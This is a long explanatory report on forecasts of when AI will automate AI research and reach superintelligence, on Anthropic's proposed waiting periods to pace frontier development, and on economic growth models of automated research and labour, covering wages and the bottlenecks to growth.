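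OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute or headcount they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of compute or 40% of headcount. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3x, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. However, the question compares new AI with older AI, so the answers leave out whatever researchers had already gained from GPT-5.2. Tadepalli thinks the true uplift is higher than 1.3x, but not by very much. The survey is still decent evidence against a 7x uplift at OpenAI.

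He also points to Google DeepMind, whose best public model had been far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI six months earlier but had roughly caught up by late November. If AI's help with research were now decisive, the companies with the best internal models should have pulled further ahead. This is weaker evidence than the survey, because public models may be a poor guide to what the companies use internally.

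### Other forecasters and their milestones

Other forecasters often predict different events, so their dates can't be compared directly. Clark's May 2026 forecast is for a frontier model that could train its own successor without human help. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses SAR as its milestone. Technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) about AI that is at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

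Two of Patel's guests also gave forecasts. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center and a new member of OpenAI's board, discussed superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, about an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert.

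| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Clark | A frontier model that can train its successor alone | 30% by the end of 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| METR (Kwa's model) | 99% of AI R&D automated | Median of 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
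| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year |

Christiano's forecast is among the most aggressive, although his probability is lower than some of the others. A superintelligence that could overthrow a government would presumably be better than people at AI research, so his chance of a SAR within a year should be at least one in three. Erdil's 20% doesn't imply a minimum for his SAR forecast, because he could expect an automated AI researcher soon and still think that other kinds of expertise will take much longer. His median for full automation, apparently of work in general, is 2040.

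In November, Cotra extrapolated from her tenfold estimate. If AI lets researchers do about a year's work in a month, they should build better AI sooner, which should speed up research further. If this acceleration compounds, superintelligence arrives within a year. She calls the extrapolation naive and the tenfold estimate very uncertain. The extrapolation also depends on AI researchers improving faster than new discoveries get harder to find.

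Clark thought 2028 more likely than 2027 because AI research needs some creativity and unorthodox ideas, which AI had not yet shown in a transformative way. He noted that AI had produced nothing as striking in the ten years since Move 37, a surprising move AlphaGo made in a 2016 Go match. That reason has weakened since May, because by October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. But solving a problem that someone else has stated is different from finding a new direction for AI research. Clark said that if the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2028, he would conclude that the present approach has a fundamental deficiency and needs human invention to overcome it. A chip shortage or a deliberate slowdown could also cause a delay, so missing that date would not prove the deficiency exists.

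Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He now thinks that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. He changed his view after watching AI's progress in fields where results are easy to verify, such as mathematics, and considering what it implied for AI research.

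### What the sceptics dispute

The sceptics reject different steps in these forecasts. Three things count against an early SAR: the InnovationEval result from Owen and Bye of Epoch AI, the rejected papers in the test by Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, and Nathan Lambert's doubts, in his newsletter Interconnects, about how much easily checked research matters. This evidence predates METR's assessment, and Lambert's essay is from 2025. It concerns what AI cannot yet do, but gives little indication of how long those gaps will last.

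Tadepalli's main objection concerns the step from SAR to TED-AI. The AI Futures Model treats TED-AI as a further milestone of AI research, so anything that speeds up AI research brings it closer. People who expect superintelligence much later usually think this step needs something from outside AI research, such as data from other fields. METR studied only how fast Anthropic improves its AI, so its findings give them no reason to change their minds. If the chance of a SAR in 2027 is 70% and the chance of TED-AI before 2028 is 50%, then a SAR that arrives in 2027 would have to lead to TED-AI by the end of that year about 71% of the time. Someone who accepted the 70% but thought a SAR would lead to TED-AI that quickly only 20% of the time would put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 14%.

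Arvind Narayanan's prediction of gradual effects outside AI companies is compatible with almost any date for SAR.

### How past forecasts have done

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, and she added a few hours in case the faster recent trend continued. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours, but by 5 March her guess was over 100 hours. No measurement had passed 24 hours by then, and METR was running out of hard enough tasks, so the January forecast may never be scored properly.

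Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months typically took six to 18 months.

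| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

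Surveyed experts' forecasts were least accurate on mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027 at 7%.

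He attributes many of his errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old and new trends, but the new trend continued. The misses are therefore less significant than they seem, because a single wrong assumption can make a dozen forecasts too slow. Todd's median forecast for total revenue at the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may instead prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

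OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, a target it set 29 months ahead. Todd found that company leaders' shorter-term predictions took between one and three times as long as planned to come true. If the same ratio applies here, the automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and early 2033. Nobody knows whether the ratio holds for predictions made years ahead.

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions. Its best-known forecast, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, had AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. In December 2025 the group pushed back its date for full coding automation by three to five years. According to its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a significant reason was the new model's lower estimate of the speedup from AI before full automation. METR later found evidence of such an early speedup.

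Forecasts then moved earlier again. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to four, and cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of work to one. Greenblatt was also surprised. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he thought that full automation before 2028 would mostly require a breakthrough large enough to break the trend. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

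The *AI 2027* scenario looks too fast or too slow depending on the measure. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Their group raised this estimate to between 70% and 90% by August. But the largest AI company was earning about $65 billion a year by September 2026, compared with $38 billion in the scenario, and by METR's estimate the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

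These records are good evidence against assuming that AI forecasts are generally hype. They are weaker evidence about when SAR will arrive, because every scored forecast concerned an intermediate result, and AI could keep improving on tests while the last few research skills remain hard to automate. Forecasters who have just underestimated the pace of progress may also overcorrect. Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than as one possibility. He also suggests that many should have revised their views months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress in similar terms.

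The under-4% result is harder to interpret. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 4% chance still happen about one time in 25, and anyone who forecasts many quantities will be surprised by some. But the AI Futures Model depends heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research, so an error there affects every later date it forecasts. The miss could be due to bad luck, a faulty model or an overestimate by METR, and one measurement isn't enough to tell which.

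Forecasters have a weaker record outside technology. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* and found that its technical predictions held up, but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. This also affects forecasts of when full automation will arrive, since governments and companies may decide to slow AI down.

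### Deliberate delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the start moved from November to January. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. The delay to capabilities is short because the company's research continues in the meantime.

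Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. He proposes that the law require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Lifland estimated how a waiting period would affect the timing of SAR and TED-AI, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, did the same for superintelligence.

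| Waiting period | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Later milestones are delayed more, presumably because each of several AI generations has to go through the waiting period. The total delay stays fairly small because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks. If the delay to superintelligence grew in proportion to the waiting period, gaining one year would require a waiting period of nearly six months.

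Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Model, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm either one. Lifland's figures for 60 to 90 days also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. A company that waited alone would delay the milestone only until a competitor reached it.

Lifland would rather limit the compute companies use for AI research, and thinks they should pause the research altogether as soon as possible. A pause would stop the feedback loop, which a waiting period only slows. But chips would keep accumulating unless the pause covered them too. Research would then resume with more compute than before, so a one-year pause might delay SAR by somewhat less than a year.

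## How automated AI research could change economic growth

By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were together taking in about $100 billion a year, according to Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts. That is less than a thousandth of world output, which is well over $100 trillion a year. Revenue is only a rough guide to what AI adds to the economy, because it includes money the companies pass on to suppliers of chips and electricity and leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay. But even if the true contribution were several times larger, it would still be under 1% of world output.

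The effects on productivity and jobs also look small so far. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised September 2025), a review of growth models, cites a study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that found only modest productivity gains from language models. One of the two reviewers also updated the economist William Nordhaus's tests for signs of an approaching take-off. Growth was not speeding up, computers' share of the capital stock was not rising sharply, and any rise in capital's share of income was modest and had other likely causes. That evidence is over a year old, but Todd's more recent review also found no large effects on GDP or employment.

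Trammell and Korinek caution against taking much comfort from this, because if automated research sets off the change, it could come so quickly that economic statistics give almost no warning. They have a point, but it also means nobody can use those statistics to test the theory until very late.

Published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade run from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). After ten years, an extra 0.1 points a year would make the economy 1% larger than ordinary growth of 2% would, while an extra 30 points would make it 13 times as large. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists estimates of 0.25 to 0.6 points from the OECD, 0.29 from the European Central Bank and 30 from Epoch AI. Much of the gap comes from what forecasters think AI will be used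 for. Many economic analyses consider how AI helps to produce goods and services but leave out its use in research.

### From using AI to building better AI

An AI product makes existing work cheaper. If an assistant saves lawyers a tenth of their hours, the economy gains those hours but nothing more until someone improves the assistant.

The ideas that automated research produces would be worth far more than the money it saves, because people can use them everywhere and build on them. Research and development makes up only about 3% of the economy, according to Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. If AI did all of it for free, the direct saving would be 3% of output, roughly what the world economy adds in an ordinary year. But an automated AI researcher would build a model that drafts contracts, then perhaps one that negotiates them, and later one that controls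 warehouse robots. These gains would reach work far outside the 3%, and they would continue for as long as the research did.

The supply of researchers would also grow much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that global research effort is growing by less than 5% a year, while total AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as total human cognitive labour. If people do 100 units of research a year, rising by 4% annually, and AI does one unit, rising tenfold each year, total research grows by 13% in the first year, 83% in the second and over 400% in the third, so AI's contribution is easy to overlook until shortly before it dominates.

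*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a century's worth of technological progress could happen in less than ten years. That would follow only if thinking is the main limit on technology, since factories and laboratories would not multiply as fast as AI researchers.

### Why growth depends on the number of researchers

Economists usually describe an economy's output with a formula such as

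*Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α)

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings and so on), *L* is labour, and *A* is the level of technology, which stands for all the ideas people have about how to produce things. The exponent α is the weight of capital in production, currently about one-third.

With α at one-third, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 26%, because a driver with two trucks can still drive only one at a time. Doubling both machines and workers doubles output but leaves output per person unchanged. Better technology can make everyone richer without more machines or workers. Unlike a truck, a design for a better engine can be used by every factory in the world at once.

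Lasting growth in living standards therefore requires new ideas, and those require researchers. In the standard model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to

*R*^λ / *A*^β

where *R* is the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and a lower value allows for duplicated work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

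For technology to keep growing at a steady rate, *R*^λ has to rise as fast as *A*^β. In the long run, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers. This ratio is the whole economy's equivalent of *r*, the returns to research in AI software. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one-third for the ratio, from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, technology improves by 1% a year if the number of researchers rises by 3% a year. If the number stops rising, technological growth gradually slows toward zero.

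This is why growth depends on population when all researchers are human. A country can move more people into research only until it runs out of suitable ones. After that, if its population grew by half a percent a year, technology would improve by less than 0.2% a year.

### When machines can do research or production

If machines can replace human researchers, research effort grows with output instead of population, because an economy can produce more machines as it gets richer. This creates a loop in which better technology raises output, higher output funds more machines, and the machines do more research.

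Trammell and Korinek first consider this loop in an economy where only research is automated and production still needs people. Capital then grows in step with technology. Each doubling of technology multiplies research effort by 2^λ and the difficulty of research by 2^β, so progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. With λ/β at one-third, progress does not accelerate, but automating research still raises the long-run growth rate of technology by half, from 0.33% to 0.5% a year, if the population grows at 1% a year.

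Growth could still be rapid for a time. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the world's Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. Chan and colleagues' estimate is much higher, at 20 million for OpenAI alone, because it starts from the text that AI agents generate rather than from the brain's computing power. The computing power of the world's Nvidia chips has been doubling about every ten months. Either workforce could expand a long way before it strained the economy, since information processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of US GDP. Better software would expand it further without new chips, an effect Tadepalli compares to population growth among automated researchers.

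Automating production has a larger and more certain effect. If machines can do everything workers do, including building more machines, output is proportional to capital, and a shortage of workers no longer limits what extra capital can produce. Suppose $100 of machinery produces $40 of output a year, half of which goes into new machinery, while $5 of the machinery wears out. The stock of machines then grows by 15% a year, even without new ideas. If technology also improves, the growth rate itself rises.

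Land and other natural resources could slow this down, because nobody can build more of them. But they account for less than 5% of income today. In Trammell and Korinek's version with a 5% share for resources, steady technological progress of 1% a year would produce 20% annual growth with automated production, compared with 1.5% without it.

In these models, automated AI research could have its largest economic effect indirectly, by soon leading to machines that can replace workers. Such machines could change the growth rate permanently, while faster research alone, the usual focus of discussion, might raise growth only modestly or briefly.

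### The condition for explosive growth

"Explosive growth" has two meanings. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, cites Tom Davidson's definition, which is growth in world output of more than 30% a year, enough to double output about every 2.6 years. In growth theory, the term often means that the growth rate keeps rising. In some models, it rises until output becomes infinite at a definite date, called a singularity. An economy growing at a constant 35% a year would be explosive in the first sense but not the second.

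Suppose machines do all the research but only part of the work of production. Growth keeps accelerating if

λ / (1 − α) > β

In words, an improvement in technology must increase research effort by more than it increases the difficulty of finding the next improvement. The term 1/(1 − α) appears because better technology raises output, some of the extra output is used to build machines, and those machines raise output again. This effect is stronger when machines have a greater weight in production.

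For example, setting λ at 1 and β at 3 matches the one-third ratio for the whole economy. When technology doubles, the next improvement becomes 2³ = 8 times as hard to find. The table shows how much capital, and therefore research effort, the economy eventually gains from the same doubling.

| Weight of capital in production (α) | Research effort after technology doubles | Difficulty | Growth rate of technology compared with before |
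|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2.8x | 8x | 0.35x |
| 2/3 | 8x | 8x | 1x |
| 4/5 | 32x | 8x | 4x |

At capital's current weight of one-third, progress slows even with fully automated research. It accelerates only once that weight passes two-thirds, which would require machines to take over much of the production work too.

The threshold is very sensitive to λ/β. As countries have expanded research, they have had to recruit people with less talent for it, so past data may understate what additional good researchers would contribute. An AI company could avoid this problem by running more copies of its best model. Trammell and Korinek cite a study by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu that puts λ/β at about three-fifths after correcting for declining talent. The weight of capital would then have to pass only 40%, which is not far above its current level, whereas without the correction the economy is well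 short of the threshold.

The formula also assumes, as the standard models do, that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a million of them or a trillion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because extra researchers help only if they can work on useful parts of a problem at the same time and then combine the results. Research may therefore have a maximum speed, however many researchers there are. Epoch AI still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, though probably a delayed one.

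Another objection is that faster innovation could make inventions less profitable. Companies pay for innovation because it gives them an advantage until a competitor does better. If new inventions became obsolete within weeks, few companies would pay to develop them, and growth could level off even though faster progress was technically possible. Trammell and Korinek describe a model in which partly automating research lowers growth for this reason. The objection seems weaker for AI companies than for most others, because they can apply an improvement to their own research before anyone else copies it.

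### Several loops at once

A single λ/β for the whole economy averages over large differences between fields. Returns to research are unusually high for computer chips and perhaps for AI software, so a model that uses the average could fail to predict an explosion that begins in one field and spreads.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Besides the software and hardware loops, the model includes one through the wider economy, in which better technology raises output and higher output pays for more research. They call this loop economic and the loops between research sectors technological. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

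Feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate progress can do so together. Suppose a doubling of software efficiency lets a company run twice as many automated researchers but makes the next doubling 2.5 times as hard. Progress then slows to 80% of its previous pace. If the doubling also leads to better chips and higher revenue, and these increase research effort by another factor of 1.4, total effort is 2.8 times as high and progress speeds up by 12%.

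In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research combined with just 5% automation in the other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The single-sector example required much more automation, with machines taking over much of production. Presumably a little automation elsewhere is enough because the software feedback loop produces most of the acceleration.

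The result is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of returns to AI software research, which is still very uncertain. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if task automation advances fast enough. Much of the uncertainty is then about how fast automation will advance, which recent trends indicate but don't establish.

The loops through the wider economy are also longer, which tends to make them weaker. Cunningham and colleagues show that a loop's strength is the product of its links' strengths. Suppose better AI raises output, higher output raises investment, and higher investment raises research. If a 10% increase at each step raises the next quantity by 5%, a 10% improvement in AI would increase research by only about 1.25%. Such a loop can push the total past the threshold only if the shorter loops have already brought it close.

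### Explosive growth without automated research: GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) links spending on AI to the automation of work and the growth of the world economy. Users can change its assumptions in an online simulator.

The model has three parts. The first converts spending on chips and on hardware and software research into effective compute. The second converts effective compute into automation. Between a lower and an upper threshold, each tenfold increase in training compute automates the same additional share of tasks. If AI could do 10% of tasks at the lower threshold and all of them at an upper threshold a million times higher, each tenfold increase would add 15 percentage points. The third part calculates output from human workers, AI workers and ordinary capital, and some of that output pays for more AI.

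In the GATE model's default scenario, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, according to *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a sceptical podcast episode about the model. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* describes large gains arriving over roughly a decade as AI takes over more tasks, although the tasks it can't yet do hold back production in the meantime.

Output grows in GATE because AI turns labour into something the economy can build more of. None of the growth comes from automating research that raises productivity across the economy. The current version leaves this out and holds that productivity constant, according to a footnote in the GATE paper. GATE is therefore evidence about what would happen if AI replaced workers, but it does not show that automating AI research would have the same effect. Epoch AI points out that including progress in other technologies would make growth faster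 still.

Other assumptions make GATE's growth too fast. In the model, an imaginary planner who knows exactly how AI will develop chooses how much to invest, taking everyone's future consumption into account. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the planner's best choice in 2025 was to spend $25 trillion on AI. The sum is so large because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could eventually do their work. By comparison, the commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project was $500 billion. Since nobody invested close to $25 trillion in 2025, the world economy was never on course for the default scenario's 23% growth in 2027.

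Two optional settings reduce investment. One makes the planner ignore some of the benefits of research, as private companies do when they can't charge for everything others learn from them. The other makes the planner unsure whether automation will reach every task. In GATE, software can also replace people at any task without additional equipment, although many jobs would need robots. Epoch AI acknowledges that this produces some unrealistic predictions, including an immediate shift of about 20% of world output.

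### Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme futures for an advanced economy between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive but never works on its own. In Agent World, AI agents can replace both workers and researchers. Each agent does the work of one to ten people in production, and starting sometime between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents can grow faster than the supply of computing power.

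Since nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different ones.

| Scenario | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean output in 2045, relative to Tool World |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.97x |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1x |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55x |

The report variously puts Agent World's economy in 2045 at three times, 3.6 times and nearly four times the size of Tool World's. All three figures reflect an average that is pulled up by a few extreme simulations, including some in which output is several orders of magnitude higher. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would be only about 1.7 times as large after 20 years, which is still an enormous difference but about half what the report gives.

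Agent World's advantage is partly built into the assumptions. Tool World can grow only as fast as its human population and their ideas allow, and Agent World does not have that limit, so Sytsma calls its faster growth unsurprising. The size of the advantage depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can run, for which Sytsma's range spans a factor of 1,000, and then on how much the economy invests in computing. In about 2% of simulations, agents are so expensive or inefficient that Tool World ends up slightly ahead.

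Growth rises most in simulations where AI agents make up over 90% of researchers. Sytsma variously puts annual growth in these simulations at more than 15, 25 and 30 percentage points above Tool World by 2045. Where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, the gain is marginal. Sytsma takes this to suggest that partial adoption would capture only a fraction of the benefits. However, Sytsma did not vary the share of AI researchers separately; it is a result of each simulation. Agents dominate research in the simulations where they are cheap and plentiful, and such agents also raise growth by working in production.

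The apparent conflict between Sytsma's result and that of Davidson and colleagues, who get a singularity with only 5% automation outside software, comes from a difference in their models. Sytsma's model has one research sector for the whole economy, in which ideas get harder to find at the average historical rate. It has no separate software sector with higher returns that could start an explosion while humans still did most other research.

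Sytsma also assumes that the agents are safe, that workers change jobs without disruption and that energy supplies keep up, so he treats Agent World as an upper bound. He estimates that the safety of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's annual output in 2025 to justify giving up the extra growth, depending on how much society dislikes risk. That is a small amount to give up to avoid a catastrophe, but the estimate counts only growth up to 2045 and discounts future output by 8% a year.

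### How the models compare

These models disagree mainly because they automate different things.

| Model | What AI replaces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Korinek, research only | All researchers | Long-run technological growth rises by half, after a possible burst |
| Trammell and Korinek, production only | All workers outside research | Growth rises dramatically |
| Davidson and colleagues | All software researchers, plus 5% automation elsewhere | Singularity within six years |
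| GATE | All workers, in stages | Growth of 23% in 2027 by default |
| Sytsma, Agent World | Workers and researchers | Median growth of 4.6% a year to 2045 |

Growth rates are far lower in Agent World than in GATE, although both allow AI to replace every worker. One reason is that Sytsma limits investment in computing to between 0.3% and 10% of output, whereas GATE's planner can invest as much as seems worthwhile. Growth rates in such models therefore depend heavily on how much people are willing to invest, as well as on what AI can do.

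Economists who forecast from their own judgement rather than a model expect much less growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey that included a scenario in which AI matches highly competent chief executives by 2030 and robots can do all the work in autonomous factories. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. If it happened, the median economist expected US growth of 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% in their general forecast. By 2050 the economy would be 25% larger than under that forecast.

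So most of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted that very capable AI was coming. The surveyed economists may be allowing for slow adoption and for work that AI can't speed up, which the models mostly leave out or give little weight. They may also be relying on historical growth rates from an economy where people did all the research.

### Wages and who gains

Automating AI research would not by itself make most workers poorer. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if only research were automated, labour would probably keep a positive share of income, because production would still need people. AI researchers would be the first to face competition from machines, followed by everyone else once those machines produced AI that could do other jobs.

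Once AI can replace workers generally, nearly all the additional income goes to the owners of capital, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Wages could still rise if the economy grows enough to offset the smaller share. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and pays 60 in wages. If output rises tenfold and labour's share falls to 10%, total wages rise to 100. If the share falls to 3% instead, total wages fall to 30.

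The effect on wages depends heavily on how closely machines resemble workers. If a robot can do exactly what a worker does, employers have no reason to pay the worker more than the robot costs, and wages stagnate or grow slowly however rich the economy becomes. If people remain even slightly better suited to some jobs, wages can rise quickly, because machines become abundant while people stay scarce. Trammell and Korinek compare this to immigration. Newcomers with the same mix of skills as the existing population leave wages unchanged once there is enough capital for everyone. Newcomers with different skills raise the total wages of existing workers, although those who do the same jobs as the newcomers may earn less.

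Two further effects could push wages down. Investors might buy robots instead of the equipment that makes human workers productive. For example, a delivery driver earns little without a truck, and investors have less reason to buy trucks for drivers as robots improve. A growing number of machines would also compete with people for limited land and natural resources, which could have a similar effect on wages.

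Wages may rise before they fall. When AI takes over half of the tasks that people still do, the same number of people can concentrate on the other half, where their work is still essential. Each worker becomes more valuable as machines produce more of everything else. This effect ends when no such tasks remain. In a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise, then fall to a low level and stay there. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise robust but think the later fall depends on the details of the transition. An early rise in wages would therefore be poor evidence that workers will do well in the end.

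Some work might keep its value because customers want a person to do it. Korinek suggests childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI. Economic theory can't predict how much people would pay for these services in a much richer society.

Studies that Trammell and Korinek cite found that AI narrowed differences in performance between workers in programming, customer service, writing and legal analysis, but widened them in debating and among entrepreneurs in developing countries. AI assisted people in these studies, so the results give little indication of how it affects inequality between workers when it replaces them.

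The simulations provide little information about who would gain. GATE models two extreme cases, in which displaced workers either move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the labour force for good, but it measures welfare through a single representative household. Sytsma leaves out distribution. If labour's share of income falls towards zero, people who own a lot of capital would gain the most. People who live mainly on wages tend to save less, so many would have little capital to fall back on. Their living standards would depend on whether wages rose even as labour's share fell, or how much of the new income governments redistributed.

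## What could keep the economic effect small or slow

Some growth models reach a singularity within six years of automating software research, but economists asked to assume very capable AI by 2030 expected US growth of only 3.5% a year. Four things could explain much of that gap: research may contribute less to growth than the models assume, a few tasks may hold back all the others, factories and laboratories take years to build, and organisations change slowly.

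### Research as a small source of growth

Between 1988 and 2022, US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year. Roughly half of that growth came from giving workers more machinery and other capital. Research contributed only about 0.4 percentage points, or a fifth, according to Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), which combines official statistics with a study of publicly funded research. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of known methods between firms.

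If research adds this little to output, AI should be worth more in ordinary jobs than in research. Epoch AI estimates that 1% more labour raises US output by about 0.6%, probably around five times as much as 1% more research does. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour.

This way of accounting for growth probably understates research's contribution, because new ideas are part of the reason firms buy more machinery. In the standard growth model, with capital's weight at one-third, each point of technological progress eventually adds another half point of growth through extra capital. Research would then have contributed 0.6 points a year, still just under a third of the total. Epoch AI adds that even if research caused all technological progress, 1% more research would raise output by about 0.3%, half as much as 1% more labour.

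Epoch AI also doubts that AI could take over research before it takes over most other work. It judged that of 14 tasks medical scientists do, only six, such as writing grant applications, need only abstract reasoning. Those six included just one of the five most important tasks. The others included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. An AI that could do the whole job could also do most other jobs, and employers would have automated many of the easier ones years earlier.

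The argument is much weaker for AI research, which people do almost entirely at a computer. Researchers' very high salaries also make the job worth automating early, and few regulations apply. By August 2026 Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, while the wider economy showed no large effect on output or employment. So far automation seems to be further along in AI research than in ordinary work, the opposite of the order Epoch AI expected. But Epoch AI's prediction was about full automation, which no company has reached.

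Epoch AI disputes the route to rapid growth more than the size of the effect. It accepts that automating all research and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. Adding four points would require research's contribution to rise about elevenfold from today's 0.4 points. Epoch AI also thinks that automating labour in general could make the economy grow ten times as fast as today, or faster. On this view, AI would transform the economy mainly by doing millions of ordinary jobs, and people would notice the disruption well before scientific and technological progress accelerated sharply. Automating AI research could still start the process if it quickly led to AI that could do those jobs.

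### Weak links

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist (not the Jones who estimated research's share of the economy), uses the space shuttle Challenger to illustrate weak links, the tasks that limit what all the others can achieve. The shuttle broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, and the quality of its other parts made no difference. In another of his examples, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI* (2026), the computer on an ordinary desk now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but the person using it is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

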